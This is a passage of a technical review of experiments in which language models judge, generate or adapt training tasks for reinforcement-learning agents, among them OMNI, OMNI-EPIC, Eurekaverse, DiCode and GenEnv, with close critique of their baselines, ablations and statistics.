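Sullivan and colleagues repeated the Crafter experiment with their own versions of learning progress and OMNI. They replaced the method of choosing tasks in the original open-source training code with these versions, but didn't name the language model they used as the judge. The success rates matched those of the original code over 10 million steps of training, which makes it unlikely that a programming error produced OMNI's result. The experiment is a weaker test of the idea itself, because it used the same game, list of tasks and agent.

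When Sullivan and colleagues chose tasks by the learnability score, p(1 − p), agents did significantly better in Crafter than with learning progress. They also tried adding OMNI's filter to this better method, but it didn't help, whether they sampled every task in proportion to its score or sampled only from the tasks with the highest scores.

So the judge's benefit in Crafter depends on which task-selection method it is added to. This may be because p(1 − p) gives mastered tasks almost no weight, so the agent soon stops practicing repeats of a familiar task even without a judge to label them boring. With learning progress, noise may make the agent keep returning to repeats it can already do.

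The measure may also understate the filter's value. Sullivan and colleagues report the mean success rate over all tasks, so collecting nine pieces of coal counts as much as making an iron pickaxe. A filter that helped only with the 15 interesting tasks would barely change that mean. Even so, OMNI's gain over learning progress was larger than the interesting tasks alone could account for, and that broader gain did not appear when the starting point was p(1 − p).

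Crafter may also be unusually favourable to any curriculum. Sullivan and colleagues note that becoming good at one task in Crafter immediately makes the next one learnable, because the agent then has the tools and knowledge it needs. They also tried several curriculum methods in Procgen, a collection of small video games; NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game; and Neural MMO, a simulated world with 128 agents. In NetHack and Neural MMO, no automatic curriculum led to better final results than choosing tasks at random.

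Those comparisons left out OMNI because their tasks were maps and levels identified only by a number, and a language model can't tell from a number whether level 83 is more interesting than level 84. Sullivan and colleagues saw no obvious way to describe an arbitrary game world to a language model. Any judge of this kind needs tasks whose important differences someone can describe in words.

### Asking what a task leads to

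The closest test with a recent model is *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026), in which Gemini 3.7 Flash, a Google model, was asked which tasks would help the agent learn others. The paper measures the effect of adding these judgments to learning progress, but it doesn't replicate OMNI because it asks the model a different question.

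A curriculum based on learning progress always picks the task on which the agent will improve most. Pappalardo and colleagues show that this is the best choice if every task matters equally, practice on one task has no immediate effect on the others, and practice now doesn't change how much the agent can learn later. The last two conditions are false in most games. For example, learning to make a wooden pickaxe is valuable mainly because of what the agent can learn afterwards.

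Measuring such effects would take a great many training runs, so Pappalardo and colleagues have the language model predict them before training starts. They wrote 256 goals for Craftax, a larger game in the style of Crafter with nine floors. For every ordered pair of goals, the model predicts whether learning the first would help with the second, either directly or by making later practice more productive. It does this five times with the goals in different orders. If it predicts a benefit in four of the five passes, the link gets a strength of 0.8.

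Apart from some rescaling, the priority of a goal is then

priority = √|learning progress on the goal| × (importance of the goal + value of what it leads to)

The method calculates the value of what a goal leads to by following chains of at most two links to goals the agent has not yet mastered. Each link multiplies the value by the link's strength and by 0.3, so distant benefits count for less. A link of strength 0.8 to an unmastered goal of importance 1 adds 0.24, and a chain of two such links adds about 0.06.

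A second set of predictions covers goals that the agent always fails. For each goal, the model either labels it as one a beginner could start learning or lists up to three others that the agent should master first. As the agent gets better at those, the method has it practice the original goal more, even if it has never achieved that goal. A model with knowledge of the game's rules can at least guess how far out of reach a goal is, which repeated failures don't show.

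In the first experiment, each run had a single target, and the other 255 goals were useful only as practice. The four targets were reaching the dungeon, defeating a skeleton, holding 64 pieces of wood, and placing a furnace. Pappalardo and colleagues trained five agents per method for about 1.5 billion steps. With both kinds of prediction, the mean success rate was 44% for the dungeon, 17% for the wood and 79% for the furnace. With learning progress alone, it was 2%, 0% and 0%. Both methods ended with similar success on the skeleton, though agents learned faster with the predictions. Agents that practised only the target had a final success rate of zero on all four. Results varied widely between runs.

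The differences are large, but learning progress was at a disadvantage. Only the target had any importance, so until the agent made some progress on it, the plain method could not rank the other 255 goals and sampled them equally. The comparison shows that information about how tasks relate is valuable, but a method using any reasonable source of that information might have beaten one that had none.

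Pappalardo and colleagues ran a better check on the model's judgments by shuffling the names of the goals in the network of predicted links. The agent received just as much guidance, but most of it was wrong. Some of the benefit remained. In the successful runs for the dungeon and the furnace, the researchers found that the shuffled network had, by luck, still given high value to a real prerequisite, such as getting a wooden pickaxe. This suggests that the benefit depends on picking out a few correct stepping stones, and that the method can tolerate many errors in the rest.

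When one kind of prediction was removed at a time, the predicted links between goals proved more important than the predictions about readiness. Without the links, no agent had any success on the wood or furnace targets by the end of training. The readiness predictions often led to earlier first successes, but they delayed progress on the furnace and did not reliably improve final results.

The second experiment is closer to OMNI's because all 256 goals counted equally. The model's predictions gave an ordinary agent a modest early lead over one using learning progress alone, but the lead disappeared by the end of training. The two methods reached nearly the same goals, and about 94% of those achieved by either one were also achieved by the other.

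The lead lasted only with a different kind of agent that could use its behaviour for one goal as a step towards another. This agent reached a mean success rate of 31.3% with the predictions and 25.5% without them, and had at least some success on 41.3% of the goals, compared with 31.6% without them. Knowing which skills support which others presumably helps an agent more when it can reuse those skills directly.

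OMNI's gain over training on the whole list was large and lasted to the end, while an ordinary agent in Craftax only learned faster. The agents, games and questions all differ, so the comparison can't isolate a cause. But OMNI's list was deliberately full of repeats, while the Craftax list was meant to cover a broad range of goals. A judge can help more when more of the list is worthless, and if the list is already reasonable, the agent may reach the same performance without a judge. Pappalardo and colleagues also consulted the model only before training and asked only about helpful effects, so their method could not avoid tasks that damage other skills.

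### When the model also writes the list

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used no fixed list. GPT-4 invented tasks in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms, and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had done them. This is much closer to how a system that generates its own tasks would work, but the result is harder to interpret. In Crafter, learning more tasks meant that the agent had got further through a list that people had written. When the model writes the list, the number of learned tasks also goes up if the model proposes many easy tasks or if its checks report success too readily.

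*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023), which came out shortly before OMNI, gave a model even more of the work. The agent acts in a text-based kitchen, where it can pick things up, open containers, and cut and cook ingredients. ChatGPT reads each attempt and describes up to 10 goals that the agent happened to achieve, such as roasting an onion. ChatGPT also decides whether the agent has reached a goal, which determines the reward. The agent learned a wide variety of skills without hand-written goals or rewards. But the system has no separate judge that rejects goals as uninteresting, so the experiments don't test what such a judge contributes.

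It does contain a useful safeguard against impossible tasks. For the first 4,000 attempts, the agent practises only goals that ChatGPT has recognised in the agent's earlier behaviour. After that, ChatGPT receives a list of up to 60 goals that the agent has reached and combines two to four of them into a new one. Every attempt starts in exactly the same kitchen, so the agent can in principle repeat anything it has done before. The combination may still be impossible, for instance if it needs more than the 25 actions allowed per attempt, or if ChatGPT was wrong about one of the earlier successes.

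## Experiments on judging worlds written as code

In OMNI-EPIC, OMNI's successor, models write the tasks, including the world, the reward and the success check. Unlike Crafter, it has no list of known good and bad tasks, so the experiments measure how varied the generated tasks are and how many an agent learns. The first version of the paper, from May 2024, reported a single run with trained agents. Faldor and colleagues presented a longer version at the 2025 machine-learning conference ICLR that added four runs, two controls and several ablations.

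### From archive to trained agent

The archive starts with three tasks that people described in words: crossing the bridge with gaps, climbing ten stairs, and kicking a ball into a goal. Each entry holds a task's description and code. To propose a new task, the system picks an archived task at random and looks up the most similar ones, up to five that the robot learned and five that it failed to learn. The system compares the embeddings a and b of two tasks by

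similarity = a · b / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The generator reads the retrieved descriptions and code and writes the next task. Faldor and colleagues retrieve similar tasks instead of very different ones so that the generator can build on them.

Faldor and colleagues list their generator as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at temperature 0, the setting at which a model's output varies least. Much of the variety between proposals therefore has to come from the random pick.

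The same model writes the code. If the judge accepts the task, an agent trains on it for 2 million time steps, starting from the policy for the most similar task the robot has already learned. Faldor and colleagues compared this with training every agent from scratch, on 25 tasks with five repeats. The median success rate was 63.2% (confidence interval 42.1 to 69.5) with an inherited policy and 36.8% (31.6 to 53.7) without one, though the intervals overlap. So whether a task ends up among the failures depends partly on what the robot learned before it.

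A task that the agent fails to learn gets one revision and a second try. If the agent fails again, the task enters the archive as a failure, and later prompts to the generator can include it as an example of what did not work.

### What the prompt asks the judge

Faldor and colleagues give two reasons for judging whether a generated task is interesting, even though the generator's prompt already asks for interesting tasks. The generator receives only a small part of the archive, and evaluating a solution is often easier for models than producing one. They compare the process to research, where someone gets an idea from a few papers and then searches the literature to see whether it is new.

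The judge is an OpenAI model. It receives a description of the robot, the new task, and the ten most similar tasks from the archive. The prompt tells it that it is an expert in curriculum learning and reinforcement learning whose goal is to help a robot master a diverse set of interesting tasks. It has to write out its reasoning and then answer yes or no. The new task can count as interesting if any one of these is true:

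- It is novel compared with the old tasks and helps build a diverse set of skills.
- It is creative or surprising.
- It is fun or engaging to watch.
- It is not too easy for the robot at its current level, and moves towards more complex challenges.
- People would consider it useful, which makes it worth learning.

Since a task needs only one reason on the list to pass, every item makes the judge more lenient. A repainted bridge isn't novel, but the judge could still pass it as useful or fun to watch. (Fun makes more sense for another use that Faldor and colleagues propose, generating game levels for people to play.) The judge has even more reason to pass a bridge with a 20-metre gap, because it is certainly not too easy. The generator's prompt also asks for tasks that are not too difficult and that the robot can complete in the simulator, but the judge's prompt doesn't.

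The judge also gets less information than the generator about what the robot can do. The generator's prompt separates learned tasks from failed ones, while the judge's prompt lists them all as old tasks. The judge is still told to consider the robot's current skills.

One prompt in the paper does instruct a vision-language model, which was meant to serve as the success check, to count an attempt as a failure if the world makes the task impossible. In preliminary tests, Faldor and colleagues found such models too inaccurate, so they used success checks written as code instead.

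### Rules that people wrote by hand

No person reads the tasks before training, but people wrote detailed rules into the prompts. Most of these rules guard against one of the four faults or against a world that doesn't work.

| Rule | Where it appears | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| No tasks that require grabbing, carrying or stacking | Prompt for proposing tasks | The task is unsolvable, because the robot can only push things |
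| No mazes | Prompt for proposing tasks | The task is probably too hard for the robot, or has no way through |
| No collisions between objects at the start | Prompt for proposing tasks | The world is broken before the robot moves |
| No way around obstacles | Prompt for writing code | The robot reaches the goal without facing the obstacle |
| If the robot earns reward for surviving, the rollout may end only when it fails | Prompt for proposing tasks in one ablation | The robot loses reward by finishing |
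| No harm to humans, and designs that align with human values | Prompt for proposing tasks | The generator proposes something people would object to |

Faldor and colleagues don't say what prompted each rule, so some entries in the last column are inferences. The reason for the rule about obstacles is clear from an example they give the model, in which the robot has to open a door in a wall. According to a comment in the code, the wall spans the whole platform so that the robot can't go around it.

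The survival rule addresses a problem similar to the one on the bridge, where a clumsy robot is better off standing still. Suppose the robot earns a point for every time step it stays up, and the rollout ends when it reaches the far platform. A robot that crosses quickly misses out on the points it could have earned by waiting. The three starting tasks avoid this by ending only after a fall. The main prompt doesn't include the rule, and at least three tasks from the main training run end on arrival and reward the robot for staying up.

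The rule against harm looks more like a precaution than a fix for an existing problem, because people appear in these worlds only as simple shapes, such as the cylinders that represent restaurant guests.

Some human oversight remains in OMNI-EPIC as prompt text. It costs nothing extra per task, which is an advantage over paying someone to read each one. But it covers only faults that someone anticipated, and no later step checks whether the model followed the prompt's rules.

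### 200 tasks without training

Training takes about an hour per task, so Faldor and colleagues first ran the system for 200 iterations without training the robot, treating every task as one it could learn. They left out tasks whose code did not run.

The generator produced tasks very different from the three it started with, adding moving platforms, buttons, levers and moving obstacles. Its tasks formed clusters around kicking balls, delivering objects and crossing terrain. Many tasks within a cluster are variations on one idea. For example, one group has the robot retrieve something outdoors, in connected rooms, or on two levels joined by a ramp. Faldor and colleagues also count the number of objects and the time limit, three minutes or five, among the notable differences. In Crafter, Zhang and colleagues had labelled tasks that differed only in the number of objects as boring. The retrieval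 tasks differ in other ways too, but the contrast shows how much the judgment of a variation depends on who makes it.

The paper describes 14 tasks from this run in full. Four of them require the robot to pick up or carry things, although the published prompt forbids this. The robot has to sort debris on a building site, clear restaurant tables, bring back a ball too heavy to push all the way, and deliver items from a conveyor belt, but none of its six actions lets it hold anything. A robot that only pushes might still satisfy the building-site code, which counts touching a piece of debris as picking it up. Faldor and colleagues chose the 14 to illustrate the range of tasks, so four in 14 is not an estimate of how often this happened, but the examples show that the instruction in the prompt did not always prevent such tasks.

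If this run had included training, the robot's failures might have steered the generator away from such tasks. Instead, any that the judge accepted went into the archive as successes, and the generator could use them as examples when it wrote new tasks. The run is therefore evidence of how varied a model's ideas can be, but it gives very little evidence of how many of the tasks would work.

### Short runs with training

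Faldor and colleagues then did five shorter runs in which agents trained on the accepted tasks. In the run they describe in most detail, the system generated 23 tasks. The robot learned 16 and failed 6, and the judge rejected 1 as uninteresting.

The judge therefore rejected about 4% of the tasks, which saved roughly one hour of training. It accepted all six tasks on which training failed, and those took at least six hours, probably because its prompt doesn't ask whether a task is too hard. Nobody trained an agent on the rejected task, so we can't tell whether it deserved rejection.

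The figure of 16 also depends on the success checks, which a model wrote and which may be too generous.

Faldor and colleagues point to signs that the generator adapted to the robot. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks did not include pushing. After the robot failed on a course with obstacles, the next task was a similar course with fewer obstacles, which it learned. This interpretation is plausible, but it rests on a few tasks from one run, and the generator might have dropped pushing for other reasons.

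All five runs began with the same three tasks and went on to produce quite different ones. This shows that chance matters, but not how much the starting tasks matter, which could only be tested by changing them. Faldor and colleagues nonetheless take the result as a sign that the starting tasks have little influence on the system's ability to produce diverse, learnable tasks.

A larger gap is that nobody tested how useful the tasks were for training. Each task had its own agent, and no agent trained on the whole collection and was then tested on tasks from another source. Faldor and colleagues say their academic lab lacked the resources to train a general agent, and they expect doing so would be straightforward. Mitsides and colleagues, two of whom had worked on OMNI-EPIC, wrote in 2026 that methods which generate environments as code often discover isolated behaviours rather than a sustained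 progression.

### Removing interestingness

The main comparison sets OMNI-EPIC against two reduced versions, one without an archive and one without a model of interestingness. In the second, the generator's prompt no longer includes a request for interesting tasks, and the system skips the judge. Faldor and colleagues call this version "Learning Progress Only", but it does not compute learning progress from changes in the success rate. The generator receives a record of which tasks the robot has learned or failed, with an instruction to propose one that the robot can learn next.

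They measured diversity by turning each task's text into an embedding, reducing the embeddings to two dimensions, dividing that map into cells, and counting the cells with at least one task. They ran each version three times without training. The full system filled significantly more cells than either reduced version (reported p < 0.05 on the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the results).

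That p-value seems too low for three runs. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even if every run of the full system beat every run of a reduced version, the exact one-sided p-value would be 0.05 and the two-sided value 0.1. A value below 0.05 must come from an approximation, which is unreliable for such small samples, or from counting more than one result per run. The difference may well be real, but three runs can't establish it at that level. In the short runs with training, the differences in diversity were not always significant.

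The version without an archive is also a weak baseline, because a generator at temperature 0 that can't see earlier tasks is unlikely to propose anything new.

The comparison without interestingness is more relevant, but it changes both the request in the generator's prompt and the judge's verdict, and either could account for the difference. In the detailed training run, where the judge rejected one task out of 23, the request probably had most of the effect, since it affected every proposal. The judge could have mattered more in the long runs, where the archive grew larger and the generator saw a smaller share of it.

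Rejecting a task also can't fill a new cell by itself. If two versions make the same number of proposals, the judge can raise diversity only by changing what the generator proposes later, for instance by keeping near-copies out of its examples. An experiment could measure this effect by still asking the generator for interesting tasks but skipping the judge. Faldor and colleagues don't report such an experiment, so their results support asking a model for interesting tasks but don't show whether it is worth having another model check them.

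### A progress score that asks a model

Diversity says nothing about whether agents can learn the tasks, so Faldor and colleagues also needed a measure of progress. Wang and colleagues had proposed one in 2020, in a sequel to POET: the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. An environment counts if it is neither too hard nor too easy when the system creates it, and if the system eventually solves it. Faldor and colleagues add a condition to make ANNECS-OMNI:

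ANNECS-OMNI = number of tasks so far that were neither too hard nor too easy, that the system eventually solved, and that a model finds interesting given the tasks already solved

Over five runs per version, the full system scored significantly higher than both reduced versions. Five runs per version are enough to show significance because the test's smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004.

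This evaluation may be circular. The full system prompts one model for interesting tasks and uses another to filter them, and then a model scores the tasks partly on how interesting they are. The version without interestingness loses points on a criterion that its prompt never mentioned. Faldor and colleagues did a user study comparing the model's judgments with people's, which bears on whether the criterion is sensible.

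Circularity doesn't explain the whole lead, because the full system also beat both reduced versions on plain ANNECS, which doesn't use a model to judge interestingness. Its scores with and without the interestingness condition were identical, so the model must have rated every task that met the other two conditions as interesting. The condition therefore did not separate better tasks from worse ones within OMNI-EPIC's own output.

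The lead on plain ANNECS is better evidence because it is based on tasks that agents trained on. Perhaps a generator that isn't asked for anything new proposes more tasks that are too easy for the robot. But the score still relies on success checks written by a model, and it again reflects the combined effect of the request for new tasks and the judge.

Faldor and colleagues emphasise that the score kept rising for as long as they could afford to run the system. The score is a running total and can't fall, so the useful finding is that it didn't level off. However, each run had only a little over 20 tasks, which is a short period for detecting stagnation.

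### Changing what the generator sees

Three ablations keep the judge and change the information or instructions the generator receives. Each can be compared with the run in which the robot learned 16 tasks.

When the generator was given randomly chosen examples from the archive instead of similar ones, the robot learned only 5 tasks. Similar examples may help because they give the generator working code to build on. When the generator was given successes but no failures, the robot learned 7 tasks, and the generator proposed tasks much like ones the robot had already failed. When the prompt did not mention learnability, the robot learned no tasks.

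Faldor and colleagues report only one run for each ablation. The differences are probably not all due to chance. If the ablation runs were about as long as the main one, the 5 and 7 tasks learned would be roughly a quarter to a third of the total, below the full system's interval of 42% to 70% over five repeats. But single runs can't reliably measure the size of the effects or show that random examples are worse than missing failures.

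The result of zero also doesn't show how much the request for learnable tasks contributes. The ablation's prompt drops that request, but it also tells the generator to design rich environments with many different objects and terrains, which would make tasks harder by itself. The ablation does show that a generator can easily produce tasks that are all beyond the robot, and that the judge does not prevent this.

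In these runs, the number of tasks learned depended heavily on the information and instructions given to the generator, even though every run used the judge. The record of failures seems particularly useful because it shows what happened when the robot tried a task, information that neither model could get by reading the task.

Faldor and colleagues attribute some of the repeated failures to an unsuitable reward or a badly configured world. But the archive gives these tasks the same label as tasks that were only too hard, and the prompt presents both to the generator as tasks that the robot failed to learn. If a bug puts the target for a box out of reach, the generator may treat pushing boxes as too difficult and stop proposing it.

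## Experiments that steer generation by the agent's measured results

In OMNI-EPIC's ablations, the robot learned more tasks when the generator was given the earlier tasks that the robot had failed. Other systems train or test the agent on each world and give the results to the generator, with no separate model judging whether a task is interesting. Li and colleagues describe the agent's success rate as a common main signal for adapting generated tasks. Another survey, *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), lists generators that match difficulty to an agent's success rate and others that turn its failed attempts into new tasks.

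### Parkour courses for a four-legged robot

In *Environment Curriculum Generation via Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) taught a robot dog to cross obstacle courses. In their system, Eurekaverse, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes each course as a short Python function. The function returns a grid of ground heights for a 12-by-4-metre strip, along with eight points the robot must reach in order. One input sets the difficulty, so the same function can produce a low box or a tall one.

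Before training, a program runs the code and rejects a course if the ground rises above 3 metres, or if the height difference between goals exceeds 0.8 metres, twice the robot's standing height. Just over half of the courses pass. Common errors include heights in the wrong units and positions outside the grid. A sample course printed in the paper has seven ramps, each 1 metre long at the lowest difficulty and 3 metres at the highest. Seven 3-metre ramps don't fit on a 12-metre course, so at high difficulty the code would write outside the grid and crash. The height limits rule out only the most obviously impossible courses, and a gap too wide to jump would apparently pass.

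Each of the five rounds then works as follows.

1. Eight policies train in parallel, each on its own ten courses.
2. The system tests every policy on all the courses generated so far, in this round and earlier ones.
3. GPT-4o receives the courses that trained the best policy, together with its results, and rewrites each course eight times, once for each policy in the next round.
4. The next round's policies start from the best policy or, about a quarter of the time, from the runner-up.

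The results include the number of goals reached, the components of the reward, and how often the robot stepped too close to an edge. If the robot reached more than 80% of the goals, the prompt calls for a harder course. Below 20%, it calls for an easier course and another check of whether the obstacles are feasible. In between, it calls for different obstacles of the same difficulty. The prompt also lists earlier courses and calls for something new, so Eurekaverse uses the robot's results to control difficulty but relies on an instruction to prevent repetition.

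Testing every policy on all the courses makes the selection fairly robust to bad courses. An impossible course lowers every policy's score by about the same amount, so it has little effect on which policy is selected. The policies also train on different courses, so one bad set doesn't necessarily ruin the whole round.

Liang and colleagues evaluated the final policy on 20 held-out courses, each at ten difficulty levels. It reached nearly 2 more of the 8 goals than a policy trained on human-designed courses from an earlier parkour project, and did almost as well as a policy trained directly on the test courses. A policy trained among randomly placed ramps and boxes didn't improve at all. The researchers repeated these experiments three times.

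They then put the policy on a real robot, which jumped gaps of up to 75 centimetres, climbed boxes more than 50 centimetres high, walked up a 30-degree ramp and climbed a whole staircase. The policy trained on human-designed courses generally did worse, and it damaged the robot on the ramp, so the researchers stopped those trials. These tests are strong evidence because no model wrote them, and a policy that had only learned to exploit a simulator error would probably have failed.

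### What feedback added to the parkour courses

In an ablation called No Feedback, GPT-4o had to make the courses harder every round, regardless of the robot's results. The policy at first improved about as much as it did with feedback, then got worse as the courses became too difficult. In another ablation, Diversity Only, GPT-4o wrote courses one after another, making them as varied as possible, and a policy trained on that fixed collection. This policy also did worse than the full system. Training only on the courses from the last round didn't work well either, since those courses suited a robot that already had the earlier skills.

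The ablations support adapting courses to the agent, but they don't isolate the effect of using its measured results. The No Feedback version also had an instruction to keep raising the difficulty, and it might have done better without it. The versions with a fixed collection appear to train one policy, while the full system keeps the best of eight in each round, so some of its lead may come from that selection.

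Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, argue that relying on the trained agent's own attempts limits how well the agent generalises and leaves it with too little to learn as it gets stronger. Their system makes environments harder without using those attempts, then introduces the harder environments generation by generation during training. The evolved environments were consistently harder for three strong language models. That result alone doesn't show that an agent learns more from them, and in Liang and colleagues' experiment steadily harder courses eventually did harm.

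An earlier version of Eurekaverse also reused old courses in proportion to learning progress. This helped at first, but the benefit disappeared after the researchers retuned the rule that moves the robot between difficulty levels, and they dropped the method. Sullivan and colleagues found that OMNI's judge lost its benefit in a similar way.

### Who writes the reward

Eurekaverse uses the same human-written reward function for every course, so GPT-4o cannot write a degenerate one. The function rewards the robot for moving towards the next goal at the right speed, and penalises wasteful movements and steps near edges.

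GPT-4o can still write a course that doesn't require the intended skill. In the prompt's example course, the platforms stand in a deep pit so that the robot can't climb down and back up instead of jumping, according to a comment in the code. If GPT-4o made the pit too shallow, the robot would still be rewarded for walking through it.

*EnvHarness* (2026) applies the same principle to language-model agents. It changes how an existing environment behaves but keeps the original success check, so there is no need to trust a newly written one, although any flaw in the original remains. It improved results on held-out tasks by up to 9 percentage points.

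### Rewriting a game for one player

Mitsides and colleagues built DiCode, which trains one agent to play Craftax. Its generator, the open-weight language model Qwen3-235B, writes altered versions of the game, called levels. A level can give the agent tools at the start, place ore nearby or weaken the monsters. Each level's goal combines achievements from the game, such as making iron armour.

One level in the paper started the agent with iron, coal and a stone pickaxe, next to a crafting table and a furnace. The agent had to make iron armour and go down to the next floor. Once the agent could do that reliably, the generator wrote a version without the ore, table or furnace, so the agent had to find the materials and build the workstations itself.

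The system uses the agent's measured success rates to choose which level to develop next. A level can be a parent only if the agent succeeds on it at least half the time and succeeds less than a quarter of the time on every level already derived from it. The system samples eligible levels in proportion to their learnability score, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. A level with p = 0.5 is nearly three times as likely to become a parent as one with p = 0.9.

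The generator receives a description of the parent level, the agent's results on it, and the agent's results in the ordinary game. It writes a description of a new level and then its code. The only check is a short run, which about 60% of the programs pass. DiCode discards the rest because repairing them took more computation than it was worth. No model rates the levels that pass. They join the ordinary game and older levels with high learnability scores in training.

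After 2 billion steps, DiCode's agents had a mean return of 48.55 on 1,024 unseen worlds, compared with 41.59 for the best baseline. These are averages over eight runs. Achievements in Craftax are worth 1 to 8 points, and those deeper in the game are worth more. The largest differences were in later skills. DiCode's agents made iron armour in 47% of games, compared with 15% for the best baseline, and defeated a gnome warrior in 15%, which the baselines almost never did.

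The best baseline was ordinary training with no curriculum. The other three chose among random maps, one of them by p(1 − p). These three could not change the agent's starting tools or the game's rules, so the comparison mixes the benefit of using a language model with the benefit of being able to alter the game. A rule-based curriculum that constructs tasks could help separate the two. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026) describes one for Craftax without a language model.

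DiCode also took longer, about 32 hours against 9 for ordinary training on the same hardware, partly because the computer had to compile each new level. Both methods trained for the same number of steps, so the comparison doesn't show how well ordinary training would have done in 32 hours.

### What made the levels useful

The ablations, with five runs each, help explain the gain.

| Version | Mean return |
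|---|---|
| Full DiCode | 48.55 |
| Random choice of parent level | 46.44 |
| Smaller generator, 80 billion parameters | 45.88 |
| Smaller generator, 30 billion parameters | 44.38 |
| Generator sets goals but cannot change the world | 42.82 |
| Ordinary training, no generated levels | 41.59 |
| Generator sees neither the parent nor any results | 41.12 |

When the generator was not given the parent level or the agent's results, its levels gave no advantage over ordinary training. But this ablation, like No Feedback in Eurekaverse, also changed the instructions. The generator was instructed to pick a skill at random, which could by itself produce levels unsuited to the agent's stage of training.

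Choosing parents at random kept about 70% of DiCode's gain in mean return, but success against gnome warriors fell from 14.7% to 0.6%, and success against gnome archers from 11.2% to 0.1%. Selection by p(1 − p) seems to matter most for skills that depend on a long series of earlier ones. The mean return understates these losses because the agents earn most of their points from easier achievements.

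When the generator could only set goals, most of the gain disappeared, so the main benefit came from changing the world to make a hard skill easier to practise. Writing such levels well requires some judgement about the game, which may be why smaller generators did worse. DiCode prompts the generator to identify what is holding the agent back and to justify the next level. No second model accepts or rejects levels, but the generator's judgement still shapes each one.

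### When the agent ignores the goal

The success rates in DiCode were misleading at first because agents ignored the levels' goals and collected easy points from Craftax's ordinary rewards. Reaching the goal also ends the attempt, so without an extra reward an agent could lose points by finishing early.

This made the levels little more useful than the ordinary game. It also made the success rate a misleading measure of difficulty. The generator might respond to a low rate by making the goal easier, and the agent could ignore the easier goal too.

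Mitsides and colleagues added a bonus for reaching the goal:

bonus = max(d, 2R)

R is the agent's average return in the ordinary game during the previous training cycle, and d is a fixed minimum that matters early on, when R is small. If the agent averages 20 points, it gets at least 40 for reaching the goal, which is usually more than it could earn by playing on. The bonus has to grow with the agent's skill, because if it stayed at 40, an agent that averaged 48 points in ordinary play could again score more by ignoring the goal. The system also gives the agent a list of the achievements that make up the goal, and gives no reward for achievements that the starting position already satisfies.

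According to Mitsides and colleagues, the bonus made the success rates accurate again. None of their published ablations removes it, so the size of its effect is unknown. It can't explain all of DiCode's gain, because the version that only set goals also had the bonus and did little better than ordinary training.

The success check can also leave out part of the goal. The objective of Level 532, which is printed in the paper, requires the agent to make an iron sword before entering the Gnomish Mines, but the check requires only that it enter the mines and defeat a gnome warrior. An agent can skip the sword and still collect the full bonus. The flaw is mild because fighting gnomes is useful practice anyway, but it would not show up in the success rate.

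### Training the generator to aim for 50%

In Eurekaverse and DiCode, the generator reads the agent's results but does not itself learn from them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, train the generator too. The agent and the generator both start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. The generator writes variations on tasks such as calling software tools or planning a trip. After the agent has attempted a batch of variations, the generator earns

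generator's reward = exp(−β(p − 0.5)²)

where p is the share of the batch that the agent solved and β sets how quickly the reward falls as p moves away from 0.5. The generator learns only from batches with p between 0.4 and 0.6.

Guo and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the expected squared size of the agent's learning update is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), hence the 50% target. They also bound the chance that noise makes the reward rank two kinds of task in the wrong order:

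chance of a wrong ranking ≤ 4 · exp(−(2/9) · g² · n)

Here n is the number of attempts at each kind of task, and g is how much closer one true success rate is to 0.5 than the other. With g = 0.3, the bound falls below 5% after about 220 attempts. With only a few attempts, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, although the actual error rate may be much lower.

The agent trained with GenEnv averaged 53.6 across five benchmarks, compared with 33.0 for the original model. Comparing GenEnv with an untrained generator that also wrote new tasks throughout training is a fairer test of the generator's reward, and GenEnv won by 12.3%. Its lead was smaller, 0.458 to 0.438 on validation, over an agent trained on 3.3 times as much data that Google's stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance.

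The reward has two weaknesses. Because p is an average over a batch of different tasks, a batch of two trivial and two impossible tasks earns the maximum, even though the agent can learn little from any of them. The generator also writes each task's reference answer or success check. If half the answers in a batch were wrong, an agent that solved every task correctly would score 50%, and the generator would again earn the maximum. The gains on outside benchmarks show that many of the tasks were useful, but Guo and colleagues don't report how many answers and checks were correct.

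Other experiments with a 50% target were less successful. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a test in which a model received the highest reward for proposing questions that the solver answered correctly half the time. The solver's final validation accuracy fell by 2%.

*Search Self-play* (2025) normally gave the generator no reward for an invalid question. When the researchers changed this to a penalty of 0.1, the share of valid questions fell towards zero. The solver's reward kept rising, but only because the solver was training repeatedly on a small stock of old questions. Someone watching only that reward would not have noticed that the supply of new tasks had collapsed.

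### A model that sets its own exercises

*From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the model much less freedom. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, learns to guide several characters across a grid without colliding or falling into holes. Between rounds of training, the same model chooses the settings for the next 4,000 puzzles. For each of eight grid sizes, it sets what share of the puzzles use that size, the density of holes, and how often a character has to wait for another to pass. People wrote the puzzle generator and the reward, so the model cannot introduce a faulty success check.

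The researchers trained the model on puzzles with two characters and tested it on puzzles with more. With three characters, it found valid routes in 51.67% of puzzles, compared with 40.42% for a model trained with one random choice of settings. With five, the figures were 18.67% and 15.11%.

The researchers also varied the information the model received when choosing settings. The best version included a breakdown of recent failures, general guidance, a history of earlier settings and results, and the current stage of training. Adding details of the training algorithm and reward lowered the three-character result to 38.83%, slightly below the result with random settings.

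The model also did worse when it received its own summary of the previous round, because it followed the summary even when the new failure counts supported a different conclusion. Chen and colleagues conclude that the prompt should include facts where possible, not only interpretations of them.

Training on the puzzles also helped the model choose settings. When an untrained copy chose them, the three-character result was 45.21%. That copy allocated all its first-round puzzles to the four smallest grid sizes, while the trained model used all eight sizes and allocated only 5% of the puzzles to the largest.

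The reported lead is probably somewhat too large, because Chen and colleagues picked the best of six prompt versions using the same tests they use for the final results. Their main baseline was also a random configuration rather than an expert-tuned one. They claim the small model designs environments better than larger commercial models do, but their tables compare those models only as puzzle solvers.

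### Measurement against opinion

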